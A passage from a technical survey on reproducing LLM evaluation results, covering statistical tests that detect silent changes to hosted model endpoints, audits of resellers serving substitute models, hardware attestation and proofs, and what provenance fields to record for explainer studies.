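The old and new models should also run under the same conditions. In an *interleaved* run, the evaluator sends requests to the two endpoints in random order over the same hours. If the models ran at different times, a busy afternoon or a temporary fault could affect only one of them and look like a difference in quality. Interleaving doesn't help with a fault that affects only one endpoint, such as the misrouting of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

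Once the provider retires the old endpoint, nobody can measure O(now). An evaluator who expects this can test a third model, a bridge, beside the old one before it disappears, and test the bridge again beside the new model:

estimated lead = [N − B](autumn) + [B − O](summer)

If the two differences are independent and each has a standard error of 1.5 points, their sum has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The estimate also assumes that the bridge hasn't changed, so downloaded weights make a better bridge than another hosted model. Without a bridge, the evaluator can look for another host that still serves the old snapshot, though that host may use different software. If no other host serves it, the evaluator can only report both scores with their dates and state that the gap between them includes an unknown amount of drift.

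### Benchmarks as change detectors

An anchor run measures how much a particular score has moved, but it is a weak test of whether the system has changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five open models with eight-bit copies. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 percent and its copy 77.8. On the science test GPQA, the copy scored higher, at 33.2 percent against 29.6. The copy of the smaller Llama-3-8B scored about five points lower than the original on a mathematics test, but most of the differences were small. A host could therefore switch to an eight-bit copy without visibly changing its scores on many benchmarks.

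Frequent benchmarking is also expensive. The DailyBench project tested five hosted models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The methods below compare the *distribution* of outputs, meaning how often the system gives each possible response to the same prompt, regardless of whether the responses are correct.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a changed system as a two-sample test. The auditor collects one sample of completions from the endpoint and another from a reference, which can be the published weights of an open model or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

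In their main experiments, the auditor uses 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages as prompts and asks for a continuation of each. An average of ten completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, gives 250 from each source. The test then counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. Let k be this count, x and x′ two completions from the reference, and y and y′ two from the endpoint. The distance between the sources is

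D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average over pairs. If two completions from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and two from different sources agree at 10, D is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If both sources have the same distribution, D should be close to 0.

The auditor can use a *permutation test* to check whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. A program pools the two samples, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates D, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If ten of those 1,000 random distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

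With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test typically detected a real difference 77.4 percent of the time (its median power). The differences included lower precision and watermarking, in which a host subtly alters word choice to make text traceable. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. It nearly always detected when a different model had produced the text, except when both models were from the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters of the swaps.

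In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and eleven endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than $1. One version of Llama-3-8B, served by Perplexity, was about as far from the original weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Cai and colleagues found the test less reliable. On smaller models, it detected an eight-bit copy less than 20 percent of the time. On larger ones, its power fell to chance when only 20 percent of completions came from the copy. Gao and colleagues' higher median also covers watermarking and a coarser four-bit format, which may explain part of the difference. Cai and colleagues also warn that differences between inference engines can cause false alarms.

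### Log-probability tracking

A sampled token shows only which word the model chose. Some services also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its top candidates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to detect changes from a single token of output.

The auditor sends the prompt "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. These fluctuate between identical requests, so the auditor repeats the request and averages the values for each candidate. If a candidate is missing from one response, it gets the lowest value in that response. With m candidates in total, and aᵢ and bᵢ as the average log probabilities of candidate i in the old and new samples, the test statistic is

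S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than expected by chance. One token is often enough because fine-tuning and rounding usually alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the probabilities for any prompt.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They report the AUC, here the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one. The yearly costs are for sampling each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

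| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking, one prompt | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the benchmark is its lower price. It was also better at detecting very small changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods had trouble detecting low-rank adapters, which change the weights much less.

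The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers, sending each a request every hour. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models. They used a strict threshold for these tests, so they may have missed small changes.

None of the 37 has been independently confirmed. Four providers were asked about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

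Only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make such monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. This raises the price of a one-token test on OpenRouter.

### Border inputs

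*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which achieves similar sensitivity without log probabilities. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

A tie is easy to disturb at low temperature. If the logits of two candidates differ by d, the model picks the one with the higher logit at temperature T with probability

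1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

In an exact tie, d is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the weights raises one logit by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's share rises only from 50 to 51 percent, which would take thousands of samples to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99 percent. If the candidates had started one logit apart, the same token would have appeared almost every time at that temperature, both before and after the change, and the auditor would not have detected it.

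Rounding and server noise make ties common enough to find by trial and error. The auditor sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer as border inputs. The reference consists of 50 answers to each of five border inputs. For a later check, the auditor requests three answers to each, 15 in all, and compares the proportions of the different answers with those in the reference.

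Five prompts are better than one because three answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. With a perfect tie, all three match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The probability that this happens by chance for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. An auditor who checks every hour would still see it several times a year, so an alarm should count only if it persists.

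On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. B3IT's AUC was 0.87 for models with a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight shifts that lasted at least four days. One matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which says the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to a newer version on 23 January, so the two hosts may have made a similar switch.

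Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more common.

### Behavioural fingerprints over time

After a detected change, border inputs may no longer be tied, so the auditor may have to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Stability Monitor, a system that uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint.

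A *fingerprint* takes 800 short requests, with several responses to each prompt. The software converts the first token of each response into a vector, so that tokens with similar embeddings count as close. For each prompt, it compares the vectors X from the old fingerprint with the vectors Y from the new one by their energy distance:

2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

This is the average distance between the two samples, adjusted for the spread within each. The software adds up the distances for all prompts, and a permutation test gives a p-value.

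An auditor who took a fingerprint every four hours and raised an alarm whenever p fell below 0.05 would get a false alarm about every three days if the system never changed. To account for this repeated testing, Stability Monitor accumulates evidence across fingerprints using *e-values*, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. E-values can be combined so that, without a change, the combined value has at most a 1 percent chance of ever passing 100, however often the auditor checks. When the combined value passes a set threshold, the software records a change and adopts the latest fingerprint as its new reference.

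Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they ran themselves. It detected changes of model family, model version, inference engine and precision at the next fingerprint, with no false alarms. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They don't report an AUC or a cost in dollars, so the system is hard to compare with B3IT, which needs 15 requests per check.

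In November 2025, the team monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at several hosts. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable, while nearly every new fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm. DeepInfra may have made frequent changes, or it may have sent requests to servers with different set-ups all along. In the second case, the dates of the alarms would be little evidence of when the system changed.

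### From an alarm to a conclusion about a score

Each method requires different access and compares new outputs with a different reference.

| Method | What the service must provide | Requests per check | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Sampled text | About 250 | Published weights or earlier text |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 in the benchmark, 24 in the field | Earlier log probabilities |
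| B3IT | First token at very low temperature | 15 | 50 earlier answers per border input |
| Stability Monitor | First token | 800 | An earlier fingerprint |

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. The redirect at Together AI replaced the whole model. A switch to another hardware supplier after a machine failed set off an alarm for the host Parasail in December 2025, and the auditors learned the cause only because Parasail told them. In one case from the log-probability study, the tokens looked different but had the same probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text. Of these changes, only the redirect would obviously make an old benchmark score useless.

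A detected change may not affect the evaluator's benchmark score. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between pairs of systems with the gap in their accuracy on a programming test. The distance explained about 39 percent of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but had similar scores because both systems failed nearly every problem, but in different ways. A detected change is therefore a good reason to repeat the anchor run, but not to adjust an old score.

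Ristea and Mavroudis recorded system_fingerprint strings for OpenAI models in spring 2026 and found that they kept changing. However, log-probability tracking of 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025, covering 6.9 endpoint-years in total, found no changes. Together, the results suggest that most changes in the string make little difference to the output, although the studies cover different periods and the tracking threshold was strict.

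The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the system is unchanged either. Three of the four methods check only the first token, so they would miss a host that shortened answers at busy times by changing its stopping rule. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and treat them differently.

An auditor could adapt model equality testing to a hosted explainer, such as Neuronpedia's NLA for Gemma. The auditor would request ten explanations for each of 25 token positions in a fixed text, then repeat the requests months later and compare the two sets. At 16 positions per request, each set takes about 20 requests, a sixth of the hourly allowance. A difference could come from either the target model or the verbalizer, and the test would not detect a change in the reconstructor.

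### Unofficial resellers

Comparing an endpoint's results with its own earlier results can't reveal that it served the wrong model from the start. This matters when auditing unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. *KBF* (2026), which presents another auditing method, adds that resellers change their suppliers and settings too often for their earlier results to be a useful reference. So the auditor needs to compare the reseller with the official API instead.

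Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced 17 such services through the code of 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Between September and December 2025, they audited three popular services, testing eight models at each, or 24 endpoints in total. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a database of known models.

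Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83 percent) failed because the closest match wasn't the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues report that another three (12.50 percent) matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version. But their table shows five such endpoints beyond their stated limit of 1.2 times the official endpoint's distance.

Some failures are more suspicious than others. In six, the closest match was a cheaper model or one without reasoning, such as the small open model GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5. In the other five, it was a related model from the same developer, sometimes a newer or larger one. For example, two endpoints for Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash. A match is only the nearest entry in the database, so it doesn't prove that the reseller ran that model.

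Two checks support the overall finding. On endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, LLMmap was right 96.0 percent of the time and model equality testing 88.3 percent. The two methods agreed in 40 of 54 comparisons on the resellers. The three services were popular ones rather than a random sample, so the 45.83 percent figure isn't an estimate for the whole market.

Some endpoints passed the identity check but still gave very different results from the official API. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they averaged about 37 percent on a medical exam, compared with 83.82 percent for the official API. On one jailbreak attack, the official model received a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67, so a safety test through a reseller would have underestimated the risk. The resellers may have run the genuine weights with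 different settings or a hidden prompt. Publishing the 37 percent as Gemini's score would have misled readers even if the model's identity was correct.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published this month, describes a cheaper audit. The auditor asks an endpoint five questions, 50 times each, and compares its answers with those from the official API. Each question asks for a choice from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models have characteristic favourites when they pick "at random". The method computes a p-value for each question and combines them so that one very low value keeps the combined value low even when the others are high. If one question gives p = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005.

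An audit of 250 requests costs between $0.003 and $0.048 once the auditor has a stored reference. Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute.

The method can also estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to a cheaper model. Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 60 percent of its answers and the substitute in 20 percent. If the reseller's endpoint picks it in 52 percent, one request in five goes to the substitute. Miao and colleagues tested this estimate only in simulations based on stored answers. It would fail if the reseller recognised the questions and sent them all to the genuine model. As with the other methods, changed settings alone can trigger an alarm, and the test can't show whether the reseller swapped the model or added a prompt.

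### Attestation and proofs

Tests from outside can show only that outputs are consistent with a particular system. Stronger evidence must come from the provider. One option is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the server starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software and model weights loaded into this area and signs a report of the digest with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The report also covers a second key, which the protected software uses to sign each response. An evaluator can then check that a response came from a system with a particular digest without seeing the weights. If the provider changes anything the digest covers, the report changes too.

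Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one H100 processor running Llama-3-8B. Throughput fell by 2.9 percent with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15 percent with a single request. Commercial services normally handle heavy traffic, so speed isn't the main obstacle. Ristea and Mavroudis identify the cost of deployment as the main limitation, since providers would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering work and a system for managing the keys.

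Attestation still requires the evaluator to trust the manufacturer's design and keys, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that it offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system. Someone must also publish the digest of the evaluated configuration, or later users will have nothing to compare with. Content filters and routing software outside the protected area can still change without affecting the attestation report.

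A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each response, it supplies a proof that running the committed weights on the input produces that output. Anyone can check the proof, and a false one is practically impossible to construct.

These proofs are slow to produce. In a 2022 system, proving a single prediction by a small image classifier took 41 minutes. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a later system for language models, takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is still far too slow for a chat service. *IMMACULATE* (2026) aims to make proof-based auditing practical for commercial services while keeping their weights secret.

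A proof covers only the computation that the provider chose to prove. It doesn't show that the committed weights are the ones evaluated in a published safety report, or that a filter didn't alter the text afterwards. If the model samples its words, the proof also has to cover the random numbers, or the provider could try several sets and keep the output it prefers.

An evaluator with a trusted copy of the model's weights can check a provider with fewer samples. *DiFR* (2025) compares the provider's output with a reference run that uses the same random seed, which removes most of the sampling randomness that the statistical tests have to average out. This works for open models but not for an outside audit of GPT or Claude, whose weights aren't public.

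## What to record so that a result can be reproduced

To check whether a hosted model has changed, an evaluator needs something from the earlier test to compare it with, such as saved answers or a digest of the weights. A *provenance record* stores these details alongside the score. How much it must contain depends on whether someone repeating the test wants to reproduce the same outputs, the same distribution of outputs, or the same conclusion.

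### Outputs, distributions and conclusions

Reproducing outputs token for token requires recording and matching everything that can change a token, including the random seed, the GPU type and, with ordinary kernels, the batch size. Researchers can do this on their own machines, and it helps with debugging because a mismatch proves that something differs between the runs. Users of a shared server can't do it because they don't control the batch.

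Getting the same distribution means each possible output is as likely as before, even if individual outputs differ. Seeds no longer matter, but the record must include many saved outputs, because a distribution can't be estimated from one output. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 500 samples for a model equality test on an unofficial reseller.

A conclusion is reproduced when a second evaluator reaches the same claim, such as "explainer A beats explainer B". The second evaluator can use new seeds and a different engine, and the claim becomes more credible if it still holds. But the record has to include the rule used to derive the claim from the scores.

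In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) wrote down in advance the rule for classifying his results. He tested whether activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. A probe counted as a confirmed failure only if it met several conditions, including that the 95 percent interval for its error rate lay entirely above 0.20. The probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an error rate of 0.229, but the interval began at 0.171, so Schwarz classed the evidence as mixed. Someone who repeated the test without knowing the rule could get 0.229 again and still draw a different conclusion.

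The record should also state how precise the claim is. Suppose one study finds that A leads by four points and a repeat finds a lead of one point, each with a standard error of 1.5. The two leads differ by three points, with a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1, so chance could explain the gap. But the repeat on its own doesn't show that A leads.

| Part of the record | Same outputs | Same distribution | Same conclusion |
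|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, precision, prompt, layers | Must match | Must match | May vary within the scope of the claim |
| Engine and version | Must match | Must match, or a test must show that they are equivalent | May vary |
| GPU type and batch size | Must match | May vary slightly | May vary |
| Random seeds | Must match | May vary | Should vary |
| Saved outputs | One complete run | Many for each prompt | A score for each question |
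| Decision rule | Exact match | Statistical test and threshold | The claim, its margin and the test |

### The fields

The record for an explainer needs more fields than the record for an ordinary language model because an explainer depends on a target model and on how activations pass between the two.

| Field | What to write down | Failure that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Repository and commit hash | Taking activations from the pretrained model or another variant |
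| Explainer | Repository and commit hash of every part | Pairing a verbalizer with the wrong reconstructor |
| File digests | SHA-256 digest of each weight file | Mistaking a changed or damaged file for the original |
| Training step | Step or epoch, and why the developer chose it | Confusing checkpoints from one run |
| Trained, read and insertion layers | All three, with the total number of layers and whether the count starts at 0 | Reading a neighbouring layer |
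| Activation | Exact point within the layer, and the scaling | Giving the explainer a vector unlike those it learned from |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | Versions and exact text, including special tokens | Adding or losing a token |
| Precision | A value for each model | Presenting an eight-bit result as a 16-bit one |
| Engine and hardware | Name, version, options, GPUs, batch size | Mistaking a default setting for a property of the model |
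| Sampling | Temperature and other settings, seeds, number of samples | Mistaking chance for a real difference |
| Test | Items, code commit, version and prompt of any judge model | Mistaking a new grader for a new model |

A hosted run needs these as well:

| Field | What to write down | Failure that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Endpoint address, host, region, pricing tier | Mixing results from different hosts |
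| Model names | The name requested, the name returned and any fingerprint | Missing a redirect |
| Time | Start and end of every request, in UTC | Failing to match a result with a later incident report |
| Raw responses | Every response, including errors and refusals | Being unable to rescore or compare the answers |

Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the endpoint address, claimed version, access date and pricing tier in a footnote or the description of the set-up. For a router, which passes requests on to several hosts, Pape and colleagues recommend also recording the routing policy, the host and model that answered each request, and whether the router retried failed requests or fell back on another model.

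The repository name can identify the model tested when its label is misleading. Schwarz's results tables list "Llama 3.1 8B" and "Qwen 2.5 7B", but both are community versions whose makers changed the models' refusal behaviour. He explains this in the text, and an appendix gives the repositories, such as mlabonne/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated at revision 368c8ed94ce4. A reader who relied only on the label "Llama 3.1 8B" would download Meta's original instead.

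Schwarz's paper also shows why the record needs to include the exact point within a layer where activations were read. He read them after the normalisation step that follows attention, whereas the study he adapted used the output of the whole block. For the Llama model he used layer 10, counting from 0, but "layer 10" could refer to either point. He also kept only the first 64 tokens of each request and took the maximum over them. He left out the chat template in his main experiment but used it in others. Changing any of these choices would change the probe's inputs.

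An exact training step may not show how a run ended. *PDE-OBS* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 441 models that predict physical fields, such as heat or fluid flow, from partial measurements. Their training schedules differed, so the team sorted them into six groups by history. For example, 257 belong to the original schedule of 500 epochs (passes through the training data), while 28 came from interrupted or recovered runs. One set of results combines checkpoints from epochs 182 and 500. The main finding was that models do worse on measurement patterns they weren't trained on. Because the team had kept these histories, it could confirm that the finding held on 117 models with matching configurations.

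Many projects don't record the software environment. Pape and colleagues found 6,098 GitHub repositories belonging to papers that used local language models. Of these, 3,860 had a file describing the environment, and 460 had disappeared or contained no code. Even with such a file, a later installation can fetch different software if the file doesn't fix the package versions.

### What nla_meta.yaml contains

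NLA releases include part of the record in a text file, nla_meta.yaml. For *Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct NLA L18*, this file gives the layer (18), the injection scale (1.01256), the prompt template and the ID of the token that the activation replaces (151655, normally an image placeholder). According to the model card, the reconstructor keeps layers 0 to 18, which suggests that layers are counted from 0 and the activation comes from the nineteenth layer.

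Such settings are specific to one explainer and its tokenizer. *nla phi4 universal av v2* (anicka) explains that the prompt must match the one used in training, and its sample code rescales each activation to length 150. The code puts the activation at token 27347, which is a star in that model's tokenizer but may be something else in another. Using a length of 150 with the small Qwen explainer would probably give it a vector far outside its usual range.

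The file for *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* also lists the tokens on either side of the placeholder, presumably so the software can check that it found the right position. The developer copied this file from the warm-up checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning followed, which is instead recorded in a folder name, "iter_000500". The release also includes an altered chat template because the base model has none, so a user who relied on the base model's files would be missing part of the prompt.

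Another setting in these files, mse_scale, affects the loss. *nla qwen3 4b universal ar* gives it as 59.87, which is the square root of 3,584. That is how many numbers an activation has in Qwen2.5-7B, while Qwen3-4B's activations have 2,560. The developer may have carried the setting over from an earlier explainer. If the training code multiplies both the activation and its reconstruction by a scale *s*, then

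‖s h − s AR(z)‖² = s² ‖h − AR(z)‖²

For identical reconstructions, the loss is 3,584/2,560 = 1.4 times as high with the larger scale as with the square root of 2,560. FVE doesn't change, because *s*² cancels out of the fraction. Evaluators therefore need the scale to compare losses but not to compare FVE.

The same release includes the identifiers of 528 texts held out from training, so others can test the reconstructor on texts it hasn't seen. It also records that the best checkpoint came from the first of five planned epochs. These details help a user choose and test the right version, but only a commit hash or digest can confirm which weights the user has.

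### Digests, copies and conversions

A matching digest proves that two files are the same, but not that their contents are right. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026), a mathematics paper with 98.9 gigabytes of supporting files, comes with one check that compares digests to detect changes in transfer or storage, and another that tests the numerical claims. Similarly, an evaluator can have the right explainer and still calculate its score wrongly.

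A file's digest can also change when its weights haven't. If a developer removes some metadata from a file and republishes it, the new file has a different digest, so anyone who checks it against the old list will think they have the wrong file. The developer can prevent this by publishing a map from the original digests to the new ones, or by also computing a digest of the weights alone, which stays the same when the metadata changes.

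Converting a model to another precision is harder to document because it changes the weights. Schwarz compared bfloat16 and four-bit versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on ordinary requests and on requests with extra characters. The scores are AUCs for separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Text | bfloat16 | Four-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Spaces between characters | 0.732 | 0.751 |
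| Underscores after letters | 0.721 | 0.715 |

The similar scores don't establish whether four-bit precision affects the probe. Schwarz couldn't verify that the four-bit file came from the same revision of the weights, and he had fitted a separate probe for each version, so he states that he can't attribute the differences to quantization alone. The scores could also be similar because several effects cancelled out. To isolate precision, a researcher would have to convert a known revision, run both versions in the same engine and apply the same probe.

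With a conversion record, a reader could have answered the question about the weights. The record needs the digest of the source files, the conversion program with its version and settings, and the digest of the converted files. The card for Neuronpedia's eight-bit Gemma verbalizer names the conversion library and scheme, and the repository keeps the original nla_meta.yaml unchanged and the original card under a new file name. But the card identifies the source only by repository name, without a commit hash, so if kitft has changed the files since the conversion, a user can't tell which version Neuronpedia converted.

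Digests can also connect the parts of a single run. *AcroMELD* (2026), which is about recovering fillable forms from PDF files, describes a *run identity* that covers the data, the starting checkpoint, the settings and the code. A simple version would be

run identity = H(data digest, weights digest, settings digest, code digest)

where H computes one digest from all four. If anyone changes a single byte in any part, the identity changes too. The system in *AcroMELD* stores these values with every checkpoint and writes its final report with a digest of its own. This makes it hard for a results table to end up with a score from different weights by accident, though it doesn't prevent mistakes in the experiment itself.

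### Three filled-in records

The table below applies these fields to kitft's Gemma NLA run on a researcher's own machine, the same NLA accessed through Neuronpedia's public service, and the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, which Schwarz used as an automated judge to check his labels. "Cannot know" marks information that the operator has but the user can't obtain.

| Field | NLA run locally | The same NLA on Neuronpedia | GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge |
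|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | google/gemma-3-27b-it, with commit hash | gemma-3-27b-it; cannot know the commit | Does not apply |
| Explainer or judge | kitft/nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av and kitft/nla-gemma3-27b-L41-ar, with commit hashes | "kitft-l41"; cannot know whether it is the original or the eight-bit copy | gpt-5.6-sol; cannot know the weights |
| File digests | Computed after download | Cannot know | Cannot know |
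| Training step | Copied from the release, if given | Cannot know for the served files | Cannot know |
| Trained and read layer | Output of block 41 of 62 | Layer 41, according to the website | Does not apply |
| Insertion and scaling | In place of a token embedding, with the scale from nla_meta.yaml | Cannot know; probably the same | Does not apply |
| Prompt | Template from nla_meta.yaml | Text sent; cannot know the verbalizer's template | Rubric and items sent; cannot know hidden prompts or filters |
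| Precision | bfloat16 for all three models | Cannot know | Cannot know |
| Engine and hardware | Versions of SGLang and transformers, GPU type, batch size | interp-engine, according to Lin; cannot know the version or hardware | Cannot know |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, seeds, eight explanations per activation | Settings sent and number of requests; cannot know hidden defaults | Settings sent; one call per item, two per pair |
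| Test | Digest of the texts, token positions, code commit | The same | 900 requests and 450 pairs, code commit |
| Name returned | Does not apply | Copied from the response, if present | gpt-5.6-sol, without a date |
| Place and time | Own machine; start and end | Neuronpedia's address; UTC times; cannot know the server's location | API address; UTC times; cannot know the server |
| Raw outputs | Explanations and reconstructed activations | Complete responses | Complete responses, including seven blocked calls |

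The researcher can determine nearly everything about the local run. The hashes, digests and seeds come from the run itself, so the table can only show where to record them. kitft's model list gives 7 May as the date of the last update to both Gemma repositories. A later date would mean that something had changed, but only the commit hash identifies the version.

A researcher can fill gaps in the record of a hosted run with values from kitft's release if the record labels those values as inferred. The same applies to the precisions in the example command on Neuronpedia's card, since the public service may not run that command.

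The GPT-5.6 Sol entries that Schwarz reports are real, and the rest show what a user would add. He sent the judge 900 separate requests and showed it each of 450 pairs twice, reversing the order the second time. The API returned the name gpt-5.6-sol without a dated snapshot, which Schwarz lists as a limit on repeating the calls exactly. Seven calls were blocked and produced no answer. He recorded these as "uncertain" but also reported them separately, so readers know that not every "uncertain" label was the model's own judgement.

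Schwarz's main conclusion doesn't depend on which version of the judge he used. He labelled the requests himself and used the judge only to check whether disputed labels affected the results. Removing every pair in which the judge's answer conflicted with one of his labels changed the AUC by at most 0.023. A different version might have conflicted with his labels on other pairs, but his original scores and labels would be the same. The missing date would matter much more if the judge had supplied the labels.

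A blank cell in any of these records would be ambiguous, because the user might have been unable to find the value, forgotten to save it, or not needed it. Writing "cannot know", "not recorded" or "does not apply" saves later readers from guessing.

### Existing log formats

Evaluation software can write much of the record automatically. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, does this well for models on the user's own machine. Its results file includes the model arguments, batch size, random seeds, task versions and a description of the installed software and hardware. For models from Hugging Face, it also looks up the commit hash, even if the user named only a branch. By default it saves only total scores, so users have to turn on logging for individual answers.

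Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps more detail about each question. Its logs contain the messages, the model's output, the scores and the time of each step, along with the generation settings, package versions and the Git commit of the evaluation code. They can also include the requested and returned model names and the raw API calls, which makes the format a good choice for hosted models. For a downloaded model, the user should add the model's commit hash.

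The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation methods, developed a shared schema, Every Eval Ever, to bring together results from different programs, papers and leaderboards. It includes the source of a score, who ran the test, the generation settings and how to interpret the metric, with a separate part for individual questions. Converting an old log to this schema makes it easier to compare with others, but can't restore a commit hash or a returned model name that nobody saved.

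| Format | Main use | What an explainer study should add |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Benchmarks on local models | Explainer, layers, scaling, individual answers |
| Inspect | Detailed logs, including hosted models | Commit hashes, layers, scaling |
| Every Eval Ever | Comparing results from many sources | Link to the original log, layers, scaling |

The developers designed these formats for ordinary language-model tests, so the read layer and activation scale have to go into free-form metadata. Researchers who study explainers could agree on names for these entries, for example by adopting the ones in nla_meta.yaml. The fields also change between software versions, so the log needs to include the version of the program that wrote it.

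### Cost, privacy and confidentiality

The record takes much less space to store than the models. One activation from Gemma-3-27B contains 5,376 numbers and takes about 11 kilobytes in bfloat16, so 10,000 activations take about 108 megabytes. The weights of the target model, verbalizer and reconstructor take roughly 146 gigabytes at the same precision. A researcher can usually save the digests and leave the weights on Hugging Face. But the weights can't be recovered from a digest if the owner deletes the repository, so somebody should keep a copy of them for an important result if the licence allows it.

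Saving the activations and explanations greatly reduces the compute needed for later checks, because another evaluator can recalculate FVE or try a new judge without loading the target model. Schwarz released individual scores, thresholds and error counts for the same reason, and a separate program reproduced all his reported results from the saved predictions. He also released the activations needed to refit some of his probes.

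He withheld the requests because some contain dangerous instructions, so nobody else can repeat the original extraction of activations or send the same items to the judge. Conversations from real users raise a similar problem, since a complete log could expose names or medical details. Publishing only the activations isn't necessarily safe, because a trained model can recover much of a text from them. Schwarz warns that this carries some risk, and that exact scores could help someone who already has the private data to link records.

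A researcher can publish scores under random identifiers and give the texts only to people who agree to protect them. If the researcher also publishes a digest of the withheld file, those people can check that they received the original. An outsider could guess a short text, such as a name or a one-word answer, by computing the digests of likely candidates. Adding a long, secret random string to the text before computing the digest prevents this.

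Providers have reasons to keep some details secret, since hardware and routing can reveal a company's costs and a description of a safety filter can help people get around it. A provider could still publish an arbitrary version number that changes whenever it alters the weights, hidden prompt or filters. Users could then tell whether two results came from the same configuration without learning what it was. OpenAI's fingerprint was similar, but it varied too much between requests to be useful. For high-stakes evaluations, an independent auditor could inspect the full record under a confidentiality agreement.

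### A minimum record for small studies

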